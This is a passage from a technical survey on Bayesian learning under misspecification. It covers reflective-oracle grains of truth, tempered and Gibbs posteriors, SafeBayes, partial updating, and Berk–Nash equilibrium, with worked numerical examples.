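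A Bayes-optimal agent is therefore a program with access to the oracle, and the class includes environments that contain such agents. The class also includes the program that does the opposite of the mixture's forecast, but this program no longer causes a contradiction. As its posterior weight grows, consistency requires the mixture to forecast a probability of one half and the program to behave almost like a fair coin.

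Nachbar's theorem does not apply to the class because the class violates one part of neutrality. It contains optimal strategies that randomize at exact ties, but generally not their deterministic versions, which would need to detect when a tie has occurred.

Nobody can build a reflective oracle, but *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* shows that one is *limit-computable*, meaning that an algorithm can produce a series of provisional answers that converge to the right ones. There is no way to tell from the algorithm how close the current answers are. At stage $k$ it assigns answers to the first $k$ queries, in multiples of $2^{-k}$, and checks their consistency by running each program for $k$ steps. If no consistent extension exists, it revises earlier answers. It revises each stage only finitely many times, so the answers converge.

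### Learning to play when the game is unknown

If the agents also have to learn the rules of the game, dogmatic priors can again keep them on bad policies. In an example from *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, two agents play matching pennies, and each believes that any departure from a set routine probably leads to zero reward forever. One agent wants the coins to match and repeats the sequence heads, heads, tails, while the other always shows heads. The matching agent wins two-thirds of the rounds and could win them all by always showing heads. Neither agent departs from its routine, although both priors contain a grain of truth.

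Thompson sampling avoids this. The agent draws one hypothesis at random from its posterior, follows that hypothesis's optimal policy for a while, and then draws again, so it keeps trying actions that it would reject if it averaged over the whole posterior. In any computable game, if all the agents use Thompson sampling over the reflective class, the probability that they are playing an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium approaches one for any $\varepsilon > 0$.

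That left a gap, because Kalai and Lehrer's players are Bayesian optimizers and Thompson samplers are not. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, two of whom worked on the 2016 result, write that it did not fully correctly state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. They solve it for known games that repeat forever. Their condition is absolute continuity, which is weaker than positive prior weight, and they prove that Bayesian players with priors over the reflective class converge to an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium. They find this surprising for games like matching pennies, where equilibrium requires randomizing, because Bayesian players do not have to randomize. For unknown games they still rely on Thompson sampling.

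Neither result contradicts Foster and Young, whose players are exact optimizers and don't know each other's payoffs.

Wyeth and colleagues assume that every player's strategy is a program with access to one common oracle, and that each player treats the others' strategies as independent. The common oracle is a substantial assumption because there are many reflective oracles. In the example of the two commuters who want to avoid each other, one oracle is consistent with the first taking the bridge and the second the tunnel, and another with the reverse. If the first commuter consults the first oracle and the second commuter consults the second, both take the bridge. Players who share an oracle have already agreed on which of several equilibria to expect. Nachbar had warned that a learning theory that departs from neutrality assumes some coordination before play begins, and here the shared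 oracle provides that coordination.

Meulemans and colleagues drop the independence assumption. In their framework, a hypothesis describes the whole world, including the agent, so the agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations. Two similar agents in a prisoner's dilemma may then each take their own cooperation as evidence that the other will cooperate. This can support cooperation where agents with independent beliefs would both defect, but decision theorists dispute this use of one's own choice as evidence. The most general agents in the framework start from a Solomonoff-style prior over programs, and no real agent could compute their forecasts.

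## When Bayesian updating picks the wrong hypothesis for the task (2004–2026)

KL divergence measures how well a hypothesis fits everything the agent observes, but a decision may depend on only a small part of those observations. The hypothesis with the best overall fit can therefore lead to bad decisions.

Suppose there are three kinds of day, two ordinary and one disastrous. The agent has two hypotheses, A and B, and can take a daily bet that wins 1 on an ordinary day and loses 200 on a disastrous one.

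| | First kind | Second kind | Disaster | KL divergence from truth | Expected value of the bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 | 0 | −1.01 |
| A | 0.4995 | 0.4995 | 0.001 | 0.014 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.236 | −1.01 |

By Berk's theorem, the agent's belief converges to A. Each disaster shifts the odds tenfold towards B, but the 99 or so ordinary days between disasters typically shift them about 45 billion-fold towards A. The agent ends up taking the bet every day, losing 1.01 each time on average. An agent that believed B would refuse the bet, because B is exactly right about disasters.

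Disasters are so rare that understating their probability tenfold adds very little to A's log-loss. The same error can lead to large losses on the bet because the stakes are high, but Bayes' rule doesn't include the stakes.

### Missing the best classifier

In that example, belief at least reaches the best fit. It can fail to do so even when the best fit would serve the task perfectly. Grünwald and Langford (2004), in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, proved this for a problem in which the agent must label examples 0 or 1. (MDL, or minimum description length, is a related method that looks for the shortest description of the data, and it fails here too.)

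One version of their construction has an infinite list of classifiers that predict the label. One good classifier is wrong 20 per cent of the time. Each of the others is right on the 40 per cent of examples that are easy and guesses independently on the hard ones, with even odds of being right, so it is wrong 30 per cent of the time. The agent turns each classifier into a hypothesis by assuming that its error rate is the same for every example. The class of hypotheses is misspecified because the bad classifiers all agree on easy examples, so their agreement reveals the label, and no hypothesis uses it.

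After 100 examples, about 60 of them hard, any particular bad classifier has a perfect record with probability $2^{-60}$. But the list of bad classifiers is infinite, so one of the first $2^{60}$ or so probably has a perfect record by luck. If the prior weight of the $k$-th classifier is roughly $1/k$, this lucky classifier has a prior weight of about $2^{-60}$. The good classifier's twenty errors reduce its likelihood by a larger factor, about $2^{72}$. The lucky classifier therefore ends up with more posterior weight, although it will be wrong on 30 per cent of new examples. As more data arrive, other lucky classifiers replace it, and their lead over the good one grows.

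Grünwald and Langford push the agent's error rate to about 36 per cent by making more of the examples hard, while the good classifier's stays at 20 per cent. They also make the bad classifiers slightly worse than coin tosses on hard examples, which lets them extend the proof from the single most probable classifier to the agent's averaged forecast. Putting 99 per cent of the prior on the good classifier would only delay the failure. The ln(1/w) bound still holds, but each mistake adds at least one bit to the agent's log loss, so here the bound only limits the long-run error rate to 72 per cent.

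The data do contain enough information to find the good classifier. One method that succeeds adds a penalty to each classifier's observed error rate:

$$\text{observed error} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/w) + \ln m}{2m}},$$

where $w$ is the classifier's prior weight and $m$ the number of examples. After 100 examples, the lucky classifier scores 0.48. The good one scores 0.36 if its prior weight is one half, so it wins.

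The result requires an infinitely rich class and a prior with a long tail. If prior weights fall faster than $1/k$, the possible gap shrinks. Grünwald and Langford concede that Bayesians rarely convert yes-or-no classifiers into hypotheses in this way. With decision trees, for example, Bayesians usually allow a different error rate in each branch, which avoids the misspecification. Grünwald and Langford answer the objection that Bayesian inference was not designed for wrong models by arguing that people use it on wrong models all the time, because they seldom know how the noise arises.

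### Overfitting in an ordinary regression

Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found a similar problem in linear regression, a far more common method. Their agent predicts a number $Y$ from up to 50 measured quantities. Under each hypothesis, $Y$ is a weighted sum of the first $p$ quantities, plus normal noise with constant variance. The agent learns $p$, the weights and the variance, and its prior favours small values of $p$.

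In the control runs, the model was correct. $Y$ was 0.1 times the sum of the first four quantities, plus noise with a variance of 1/40. In the other runs, each data point had a 50% chance of having every quantity and $Y$ exactly equal to zero. Otherwise it followed the same formula with a noise variance of 1/20, which kept the average variance at 1/40. The same hypothesis fit best in both cases. It had the true weights, so its predictions had the lowest possible average squared error, and its noise variance matched that error.

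Over 30 runs of each kind, the Bayesian agent did very well when the model was correct. With the zero points included, it moved towards needlessly complex hypotheses, predicted badly and was overconfident about its accuracy, even though those points lie exactly on the true line. It recovered with enough data, but this took much longer with 100 quantities than with 50. Grünwald and van Ommen suspect that it would never recover with no limit on the number of quantities, though their experiments can't prove this.

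### How bad hypotheses can make a good mixture

Every hypothesis in the regression assumes equal noise everywhere, but a mixture of them can give wider forecasts at some points than at others. When all the quantities are zero, the weights on them make no difference, so hypotheses with very different weights make similar forecasts there, while their forecasts differ elsewhere. Their average forecast is therefore narrow at the zero points and wide elsewhere, which resembles the truth more than any single hypothesis does. At the zero points, which are half the data, a forecast half as wide gains 0.69 nats per point.

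Similarly, an agent that gives equal probability to 25 per cent heads and 75 per cent heads forecasts a fair coin exactly, though neither hypothesis does. An average of hypotheses can fall outside the class only if the class is not convex, meaning that it leaves out some mixtures. In the regression, averaging two bell curves with different centres can give a curve with two peaks, which matches none of the hypotheses.

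Grünwald and van Ommen call misspecification "bad" if some mixture is closer to the truth than the best single hypothesis, and "benign" otherwise. They use the term *hypercompression* for cases where the agent's mixture has a lower total log-loss on the data than the best hypothesis. In one run, the mixture's total log-loss was more than 30 nats lower after about 90 data points. If the data had come from the agent's prior and model, the probability of a gap that large would have been below one in ten trillion.

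Among hypotheses in the class with the same noise variance, those with lower expected log-loss also have lower squared error. The mixture is outside the class, so it can have an excellent log-loss and a poor squared error. Grünwald and van Ommen therefore write in their supplementary material that standard Bayes is fine for anyone who only wants a low log-loss.

### Reducing the weight of the evidence

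Their repair raises each likelihood to a power $\eta$, called the *learning rate*:

$$w_\eta(\theta \mid \text{data}) \propto w(\theta)\,p(\text{data} \mid \theta)^{\eta}.$$

Ordinary Bayesian updating uses $\eta = 1$. With $\eta = 1/2$, evidence that would have multiplied the odds by 100 multiplies them by only 10. Statisticians call the result a *tempered* posterior.

A fair coin and two hypotheses, 60 and 30 per cent heads, illustrate why a small enough $\eta$ works. The first hypothesis fits better. Each hypothesis is replaced with the true distribution multiplied by (hypothesis / best fit)$^\eta$, which turns the best fit into the true distribution. With $\eta = 0.3$, the other hypothesis gives heads 0.406 and tails 0.591. These sum to slightly less than one, and the remainder can be assigned to an imaginary outcome that never occurs. Ordinary Bayesian updating on the new hypotheses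 gives exactly the tempered posterior on the old ones, so the theorems for a class that contains the truth apply. With $\eta = 1$, the two numbers would sum to 1.125, too much for a probability distribution. The largest workable $\eta$ for this pair is about 0.34. A smaller $\eta$ also slows learning, so an agent shouldn't reduce it more than necessary.

The workable range of $\eta$ depends on the unknown truth, so SafeBayes, an algorithm Grünwald proposed in 2012, estimates a suitable $\eta$ from the data. In the regression experiments, it tried values from 1 down to 1/256. For each value, it went through the data in order, computed the tempered posterior from the earlier points, and recorded the average log-loss of the individual hypotheses on the next point. It then chose the $\eta$ with the lowest total.

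Scoring the hypotheses individually matters because a mixture can score well even when its hypotheses are bad. For the agent split between 25 and 75 per cent heads, the mixture has an expected log-loss of 0.693 on a fair coin, while each hypothesis alone has 0.837. Choosing $\eta$ by the mixture's score tends to give a value near 1. In a variant of the regression that always included all 50 quantities, Grünwald and van Ommen found that learning $\eta$ in the usual Bayesian way failed badly.

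SafeBayes did nearly as well as ordinary Bayes in the control runs and far better in the others. With the zero points included, it needed about twice as much data to reach a given squared error, which is reasonable when half the points contain almost no information.

### How well the repair holds up

Grünwald and van Ommen describe their misspecified case as "evilly chosen". The effect was smaller when the easy points had some noise. One standard prior also worked when 50 per cent of the points were easy, though it failed when the share was somewhat higher. But Rianne de Heide found in 2016 that SafeBayes clearly beat ordinary Bayes on temperatures at Seattle airport and air pollution in London, so the problem also occurs with real data.

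Grünwald's 2012 proof for SafeBayes assumes a fixed limit on how much more probable one hypothesis can make an observation than another, an assumption that fails for regression with normal noise. The proof also applies to an average of all the posteriors so far, not to the latest one. The $\eta$ that SafeBayes chooses can depend on the order of the data even when that order is arbitrary.

Later work has instead mostly chosen $\eta$ to give credible intervals the right width. In the one-parameter case described earlier, tempering changes the posterior variance to $1/(n\eta V)$, which equals the estimate's true variance, $J/(nV^2)$, when $\eta = V/J$. An agent that assumes a standard deviation of 1 when the true value is 3 needs $\eta = 1/9$. Jewson points out that with several parameters, a single $\eta$ generally can't correct all the variances at once.

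Wu and Martin compared several selection methods in 2023. According to *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence* (2026), they found that none dealt with severe misspecification in every case, though a method by Syring and Martin tended to give intervals with good coverage. That method resamples the data many times and adjusts $\eta$ until the 95 per cent interval contains the original estimate in about 95 per cent of the resamples, which requires a lot of computation. *Learning Rate Selection for Generalized Posteriors via Infinitesimal-Jackknife Variance Matching* (2026) compares its own method with a version of Syring and Martin's that may compute 25,000 posteriors for one data set. The paper's method instead estimates the necessary variances from posterior draws.

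Researchers have not settled on a way to choose $\eta$. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) proposes inferring $\eta$ itself by Bayesian methods. Another idea is to choose $\eta$ by checking whether data simulated from the tempered posterior look like the real data. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) reports an exact degeneracy in Gaussian models, so this check may be uninformative even in very simple cases.

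### Updating only part of the way

Tempering steers belief back to the best single hypothesis. Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, study a rule that aims for the best mixture instead. After each observation the agent computes the Bayesian posterior but moves only a fraction $\gamma$ of the way towards it:

$$\text{new belief} = (1-\gamma) \times \text{old belief} + \gamma \times \text{Bayesian posterior}.$$

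They work in Berk's setting of independent observations, with finitely many hypotheses and outcomes, and assume that every hypothesis gives every outcome a positive probability. The fraction $\gamma$ must shrink towards zero, but slowly enough that the agent never stops learning, for example as $1/n$ at the $n$-th observation. They prove that the agent's forecast then converges to the mixture with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. If some mixture equals the truth, the forecasts converge to the truth.

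Suppose a coin lands heads two-thirds of the time, and the two hypotheses put the chance of heads at 25 and 75 per cent. A Bayesian becomes certain of 75. The partial updater settles at a weight of 5/6 on 75, which gives a forecast of two-thirds. From that weight, a full Bayesian update would raise the weight to 0.94 after a head and lower it to 0.63 after a tail. Weighted by how often heads and tails occur, these average to 5/6, so the partial updater's small steps in the two directions cancel out on average. A Bayesian takes the full step every time, and the evidence accumulates until one hypothesis has nearly all the weight.

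If $\gamma$ stays constant, the agent's belief keeps fluctuating, but for small $\gamma$ it spends most of its time near the best mixture. The guarantee no longer holds if the agent reacts more strongly to some observations than to others. A tempered agent with a fixed $\eta$ still becomes certain of 75, but more slowly.

Better forecasts don't always mean better beliefs about the cause of the data. Suppose an agent must decide which of two states is true, and a signal is "high" two-thirds of the time in the true state. If the agent wrongly thinks the signal is high 10 per cent of the time in the true state and 90 per cent in the other, a Bayesian becomes certain of the wrong state, while the partial updater still gives the true state a weight of 0.29. If the two percentages are swapped, the Bayesian becomes certain of the true state, while the partial updater's weight on it settles at 0.71.

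### Fitting the loss that matters

None of these changes stops the agent from betting against disasters. Tempering leaves it certain of A. With partial updating, its weight on A settles at about 0.90, which implies a disaster probability of 0.19 per cent. The bet looks attractive whenever that probability is below 0.50 per cent, so the agent still accepts it.

A more direct remedy is to replace log-loss in the update with the loss the agent cares about, $\ell$, so that each hypothesis gets a weight proportional to $w(\theta)\,e^{-\eta\,\ell(\theta)}$. Statisticians call the result a *Gibbs posterior*. In the disaster example, $\ell$ is the money lost by following each hypothesis's advice. Following A loses 1.01 a day on average and following B loses nothing, so belief converges to B, but slowly, because only disasters count against A. After 1,000 days, B has the lower total loss if there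 have been at least five disasters, which happens about 97 per cent of the time.

The choice of loss matters a great deal. Jewson reviews many alternatives to log-loss, several of them designed to keep a few outliers from dominating the result. Such a loss would make matters worse here, because the disasters are the outliers. The scale of the loss is also arbitrary. Measuring money in cents instead of dollars multiplies $\ell$ by 100, so the agent again needs a way to set $\eta$.

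A Gibbs posterior can also be useless for other decisions. An agent that adopted B because of the disaster bet would pay up to 80 cents for a ticket worth a dollar on the first kind of ordinary day, although the ticket's true expected value is 49.5 cents. Grünwald and van Ommen note in their supplementary material that no one knows how to make a single posterior serve several unrelated tasks.

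## Berk–Nash equilibrium (2016–2026)

Tempering and partial updating change how an agent revises its beliefs, but economists who study misspecification have mostly kept Bayes' rule and asked what an agent ends up believing and doing when its own choices affect the data. Berk's theorem doesn't answer this directly, because it assumes that observations come from a fixed distribution, whereas the choices of Nyarko's price-setter keep changing which demand line fits best. In 2016, Esponda and Pouzo therefore looked for behaviour and beliefs that support each other. The behaviour is optimal given the beliefs, and no hypothesis in the class fits the resulting data better than those the agent believes.

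### The definition

Suppose an agent faces the same decision in every period. Let $Q(\cdot \mid a)$ be the true distribution of what it observes after action $a$, let $Q_\theta(\cdot \mid a)$ be the distribution under hypothesis $\theta$, and let $\sigma(a)$ be the share of periods in which it takes that action. The misfit of $\theta$ is the KL divergence for each action, weighted by how often the agent takes it:

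$$K(\sigma, \theta) = \sum_a \sigma(a)\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(Q(\cdot \mid a)\,\|\,Q_\theta(\cdot \mid a)\bigr).$$

The best-fit set $\Theta(\sigma)$ contains the hypotheses with the smallest misfit. An action the agent never takes has zero weight in the misfit, so only the hypothesis class restricts what the agent may believe about it.

The frequencies $\sigma$ are a *Berk–Nash equilibrium* if some belief $\mu$ over the hypotheses meets two conditions:

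1. Every action that the agent takes with positive frequency has the highest expected payoff under $\mu$.
2. The belief $\mu$ gives positive weight only to hypotheses in $\Theta(\sigma)$.

These conditions imply that the price-setter charges the high price in 1/36 of periods. In general, if actions converge, they converge to a Berk–Nash equilibrium, but they may not converge.

The first condition involves only the current payoff. In their survey, Esponda and Pouzo show that it also describes the steady behaviour of a patient agent, provided that all the best-fit hypotheses make the same predictions about the actions it takes. Such an agent learns nothing new from its usual actions, but might learn something useful from an untried one. If it still rejects the untried action, it must not expect a higher immediate payoff from that action than from its usual ones.

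### When the class contains the truth

The true hypothesis has a misfit of zero whatever the agent does. If it is in the class, every best-fit hypothesis also has a misfit of zero, and so is right about all the actions the agent takes. The equilibrium is then self-confirming. If the best-fit hypotheses also agree about the actions the agent doesn't take, they are right about those too, and the equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium.

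The driver who has never tried the back road shows the difference. She has two equilibria, always taking the highway and always taking the back road. The highway is an equilibrium because taking it never tests her false belief that the back road is slower. If the radio announced the back road's travel time every morning, only the true hypothesis would fit, and only the back road would remain an equilibrium.

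A model can also be false in general but correct in equilibrium. Esponda and Pouzo illustrate this with a government that sets inflation, an example Thomas Sargent had studied. Suppose unemployment averages 5 per cent, minus half of any inflation above what the public expects. The government wrongly thinks that unemployment is a linear function of inflation itself, and it wants to minimize the sum of their squares.

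If the public expects inflation of 2.5 per cent, average unemployment is 6.25 per cent minus half the inflation rate. This is a straight line, so the government's model can fit the data exactly. Given that line, the government's best choice is 2.5 per cent inflation, as the public expected. A government that understood the role of expectations but took them as fixed would make the same choice, and the false model would fail only if expectations changed.

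### The overconfident worker

Suppose a worker's output is $(\alpha^* + a)\theta^*$ plus random noise, where $\alpha^*$ is ability, $a$ is effort and $\theta^*$ is the return to each unit of either. Effort costs $a^2/2$. Ability and the return are both 1, so average output is $1 + a$, and the best effort is 1. But the worker is certain that their ability is 2, and uses the output to learn the return.

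A worker who believes that the return is $\theta$ chooses an effort of $\theta$. After a long run at effort $a$, the best-fit return solves $(2 + a)\theta = 1 + a$. In equilibrium, the two are equal:

$$a = \frac{1 + a}{2 + a}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad a^2 + a - 1 = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad a \approx 0.618.$$

The table follows a worker who starts at the best effort and keeps each effort long enough for belief to settle.

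| Effort | Average output | Believed return, and next effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.667 |
| 0.667 | 1.667 | 0.625 |
| 0.625 | 1.625 | 0.619 |
| 0.618 | 1.618 | 0.618 |

At an effort of 1, the worker expects an output of 3 if the return is 1, but gets 2. The worker never doubts their ability, so they conclude that the return is lower than 1 and cut their effort. Ability then makes up a larger share of output, so overestimating it distorts the inferred return more, and the worker cuts effort again.

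The worker's average payoff falls from 1.5 to about 1.43, entirely because of learning. A worker who overestimated their ability but already knew the return would choose an effort of 1 and lose nothing, because ability doesn't change what an extra unit of effort earns. Esponda and Pouzo take the example from a 2018 model by Paul Heidhues, Botond Kőszegi and Philipp Strack, who called attention to this self-defeating kind of learning.

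At the equilibrium effort, the worker's forecast of average output is exactly right, so the worker can't discover the mistake from more data at that effort. Trying other efforts doesn't fully correct it either. If the worker had to spend half of all periods at an effort of 1 and the rest at 0.618, the believed return would rise only to 0.646. The worker would not infer a return as high as 1 at any level of effort.

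Underconfidence does not reinforce itself in the same way. A worker who is certain their ability is 0.5 and starts at an effort of 1 infers a return of 1.33 and works harder. At the higher effort, the misjudged ability matters less, so the inferred return falls to 1.27. Effort settles at about 1.28, giving a payoff of 1.46.

### The buyer who ignores selection

Ignacio Esponda had applied a similar idea to trade in 2008. A buyer offers a price for an item whose quality only the seller knows, and the seller accepts if the price is at least what the item is worth to them. Higher offers therefore attract better items. The buyer knows how often sellers accept each price, but thinks the average quality of what they sell doesn't depend on the price.

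Suppose that items are worth between 0 and 100 to their sellers, with every value equally likely, and that each is worth 30 more to the buyer. At a price of $p$, the seller accepts with probability $p/100$, and the items sold are worth an average of $p/2 + 30$ to the buyer. The buyer's true expected profit is

$$\frac{p}{100}\left(30 - \frac{p}{2}\right),$$

which is highest at a price of 30, where it is 4.5.

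A buyer who has offered 30 for a long time has bought items worth 45 on average. The buyer assumes this average would be the same at any price, and so thinks the best offer is half of it, 22.5. At that price, the items are worth 41.25 on average, so the buyer lowers the offer again. The price settles at 20, where the items are worth 40 on average and the expected profit is 4.0. The buyer believes that going back to 30 would reduce the profit to 3.0, overlooking the better items that the higher price would attract.

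This result depends on what the buyer can observe. If the buyer also learns the value of every item that sellers refuse to sell, the average over all items is 80, so the buyer offers 40, which is now too much.

| Buyer | Believed average value | Price | True expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understands selection | 45 at a price of 30 | 30 | 4.5 |
| Ignores selection, sees only items bought | 40 | 20 | 4.0 |
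| Ignores selection, sees all items | 80 | 40 | 4.0 |

Esponda and Pouzo show that the buyer who sees all items is in a *fully cursed equilibrium*, a concept Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin proposed in 2005. The buyer makes the same false assumption in both cases, and the extra data only changes the offer from too low to too high.

Some false assumptions do not lead to worse choices. Suppose the tax on an income of $z$ is $0.2z^2$, so the rate rises with income. A worker's income equals their effort $x$ on average, with small random shocks, and their payoff is their income after tax minus $x^2/2$ for the effort. If the worker thinks the tax is a fixed percentage of income, they learn the average rate, $0.2x$, which is half the rate on an extra unit of income. They choose an effort of 0.83, when 0.71 would be best. If they think the tax is a fixed amount plus a fixed percentage, the slope of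 their best-fit line matches the true rate on an extra unit, $0.4x$, when the shocks are normally distributed. They then choose the best effort, even though this model of the tax is also wrong.

### Several players

In a game, each player has their own hypothesis class, and the results of a player's action can depend on what the others do. Esponda and Pouzo weight each player's misfit by how often each combination of actions occurs. Every player must choose optimally given their own best-fit belief and the others' behaviour. Their simplest version assumes that players know how often the others take each action and that nobody tries to influence what the others learn.

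In one of their examples, from work by Cuimin Ba and Alice Gindin, two overconfident workers collaborate on a project. Each receives an output of $(\alpha^* + a_1 + a_2 + a_1a_2)\theta^*$, so each worker's effort makes the other's more productive. Suppose true ability $\alpha^*$ and the return $\theta^*$ are both 1, both workers believe ability is 2, and an effort of $a$ costs $a^2$. With correct beliefs, both would choose an effort of 1 and earn 3 each.

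If one worker were overconfident and the other kept their effort at 1, the overconfident worker's effort would fall to 0.78. When both are overconfident, each worker's lower effort makes the other less productive and more pessimistic. Both efforts fall to 0.54, and each worker earns about 2.09, a loss of 30 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for the overconfident worker who works alone.

The general definition also covers players who group different situations together and learn only others' average behaviour in each group. Philippe Jehiel introduced this idea in 2005 as *analogy-based expectation equilibrium*. Esponda and Pouzo prove that it coincides with Berk–Nash equilibrium when players wrongly assume that, within each group, others' behaviour doesn't depend on the situation.

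### When actions change the next situation

So far, the agent has faced the same problem in every period. In a *Markov decision process*, the current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state. Today's saving, for example, affects tomorrow's wealth. Esponda and Pouzo (2021), in *Equilibrium in misspecified Markov decision processes*, extend the definition to an agent with a false model of these probabilities. If $m(s,a)$ is the long-run share of periods in which the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, the misfit is

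$$K(m, \theta) = \sum_{s,a} m(s,a)\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(Q(\cdot \mid s,a)\,\|\,Q_\theta(\cdot \mid s,a)\bigr).$$

As before, the belief must put all its weight on the best-fit hypotheses, and every action taken must be optimal under that belief. Whether an action is optimal now also depends on how the agent believes it will affect future states. The share of time spent in each state must also be *stationary*, meaning that the agent's behaviour and the true probabilities together reproduce it.

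A runner is either fresh or tired each day, and she can train hard or rest. Training hard earns her 10 on a fresh day and 4 on a tired one, while resting earns nothing but always leaves her fresh the next day. If she trains hard, her chance of being fresh the next day is 80 per cent if she started fresh and 20 per cent if she started tired. She wrongly believes that this chance is the same in both states.

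If she trains hard every day, she is fresh half the time, and her best-fit estimate of the chance of being fresh is 50 per cent. On a tired day, she thinks that resting would raise her chance of being fresh tomorrow from 50 to 100 per cent. Being fresh earns 6 more, so she values the rest at no more than 3 and chooses to train, which earns 4. Training every day is therefore an equilibrium, with an average payoff of 7. Resting whenever she is tired would earn an average of 8.33.

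A coach who made the athlete rest on tired days would not correct her belief. She would train hard only when fresh, and would still be fresh after 80 per cent of those days. She would conclude that hard training does little harm, and would value rest even less. Her estimate depends on the states in which she trains, and under the better policy she never trains while tired, which is when she could learn why rest matters.

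Steady behaviour in a Markov problem need not be a Berk–Nash equilibrium, even if the class contains the truth. When only beliefs change, the agent never expects new information to make its future worse. When the state changes as well, its prospects can worsen, so a single fixed belief may not explain its choices. Esponda and Pouzo show that any one of three conditions rules this out:

- The current state doesn't affect the agent's payoff, and the agent believes, rightly or wrongly, that it doesn't affect the next state either.
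- The best-fit hypotheses always agree about every state and action, whatever the agent does.
- The agent's steady behaviour visits every state.

They write that applications typically meet at least one of these conditions. The runner example meets only the last, because training every day leaves her fresh on half the days and tired on the other half.

### When an equilibrium exists

Esponda and Pouzo prove that an equilibrium exists when the sets of actions and observations are finite and the hypothesis class is compact and continuous, as in Berk's theorem. They also require every hypothesis to have others arbitrarily close to it that allow everything that can happen. In equilibrium, the agent may have to alternate between actions, as the price-setter does. The proof adds small random shocks to the payoffs, finds a belief that reproduces itself, and lets the shocks shrink to zero. The usual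 proof for Nash equilibrium doesn't work because two mixtures of actions may each be a best response while a blend of them is not.

Their counterexample shows why hypotheses must not rule out real events. Suppose an agent bets each day on one of two machines and sees only how that machine performs. A bet on machine A pays 1 if it runs all day, and a bet on machine B pays 1.2 if it does. In truth, A breaks down on 25 per cent of days and B on 75 per cent. The agent considers only two hypotheses:

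| Hypothesis | A breaks down | B breaks down | Value of betting on A | Value of betting on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A is perfect" | 0% | 75% | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| "Both are fairly reliable" | 25% | 25% | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| *Truth* | *25%* | *75%* | *0.75* | *0.30* |

If the agent bets on A with any positive frequency, A's breakdowns rule out "A is perfect", and the agent prefers B. But if it bets only on B, "A is perfect" fits exactly, and the agent prefers A. No equilibrium therefore exists. An agent that starts with equal weights bets on A until the first breakdown. It then bets on B forever, although B keeps breaking down far more often than the remaining hypothesis predicts. An equilibrium would exist if the class also included hypotheses that give A a very small chance of breaking down.

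The 2021 paper proves a similar existence result for Markov problems with finitely many states and actions. In 2024, Robert Anderson and colleagues extended this result to infinite sets of actions.

### Computing and learning an equilibrium

Zhu and Han (2026), in *A Mathematical Programming Approach to Computing and Learning Berk–Nash Equilibria*, propose a practical way to find an equilibrium, which an existence proof doesn't give. Their method applies to Markov problems with finitely many states and actions and no final period. For a given model, a linear program finds the policy that would be optimal if the model were true. A set of linear equations then gives the share of time an agent following this policy actually spends in each state, from which one can calculate the model's misfit.

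A small change in the model can make the best policy jump, which makes the search unstable. Zhu and Han smooth out these jumps by adding a reward for randomizing. In each state, the agent takes action $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{v(a)/\lambda}$, where $v(a)$ is the action's value under the model and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the reward. Each model then has exactly one best policy, which changes smoothly with the model. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the policy approaches one that is optimal without the reward.

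To learn which model to use, the agent starts with a finite list of models, gives them equal weights, and repeats three steps:

1. It picks a model at random, usually in proportion to the weights but occasionally with equal chances for all.
2. It follows that model's policy and estimates the model's misfit, $\hat{J}$, on the resulting data.
3. It multiplies the model's weight by $e^{-\eta \hat{J}/p}$, where $p$ is the probability with which it picked the model and $\eta$ is a learning rate.

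Dividing by $p$ corrects for the agent trying some models less often than others. This algorithm is EXP3, a standard way to choose among options when one sees only the result of the option chosen. Its usual analysis implies that the agent's average misfit approaches that of the best single model on the list. A further procedure drops poor models and adds new models close to the promising ones.

Zhu and Han tested the algorithm on a problem with three states and two actions. Their four models mixed the true probabilities with 5, 15, 30 or 45 per cent uniform noise. After 1,500 rounds, the agent was choosing the most accurate model about 82 per cent of the time. This is an easy test, because the model with the least noise fits best whatever the agent does. It doesn't show how well the algorithm works when the agent's behaviour changes which model fits best, which is the problem Berk–Nash equilibrium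 was designed to address.

The method selects the model with the smallest misfit under its own policy, whereas an equilibrium requires that no other model fit that policy's data better. Zhu and Han state without proof that the model selected this way always gives an equilibrium, but the price-setter is a counterexample. Among the lines that make a price of 2 optimal, the one with $\alpha = 40$ and $\beta = 10/3$ comes closest to the true sales at that price, with an error of 0.67. Every line that makes a price of 10 optimal has an error of at least 4 at that price. The method would therefore select the first line and a price of 2. After a long run at 2, however, the seller would switch to 10, because the line with $\beta = 3$ fits the sales at 2 perfectly and makes 10 look better.

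The paper's existence proof requires a continuous, convex class of models, but the algorithm works with a finite list, which may contain no model that is in equilibrium with its own policy. The algorithm also needs an estimate of each model's KL divergence from the truth, and the paper doesn't explain how an agent could get one without knowing the true probabilities. Log-loss alone isn't enough, because it also includes the environment's randomness, which can vary by policy.

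## Whether misspecified agents reach an equilibrium (2017–2026)

Esponda and Pouzo showed in 2016 that if a misspecified agent's behaviour settles, it settles on a Berk–Nash equilibrium. Their result doesn't establish whether behaviour will settle, or which equilibrium the agent reaches when there are several. Later work has approached these questions by tracking the agent's actions, the long-run shares of those actions, and its beliefs.

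### When one action lasts

The short-sighted agent described earlier has two slot machines. It knows that the left one pays half the time and thinks that the right one pays either 80 or 20 per cent of the time. If the right machine really pays 70 per cent of the time, the agent is misspecified. It starts with odds of 64 to 1 in favour of 80 per cent and plays the right machine. Each win multiplies these odds by four, and each loss divides them by four.

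If losses ever get three ahead of wins, the odds are even and the two machines look equally good. Suppose the agent then moves to the left machine. It learns nothing there about the right one, so it stays for good. The chance that the agent ever makes this move is $(3/7)^3$, or about 8 per cent. If it starts with odds of 4,096 to 1, the chance is 0.6 per cent.

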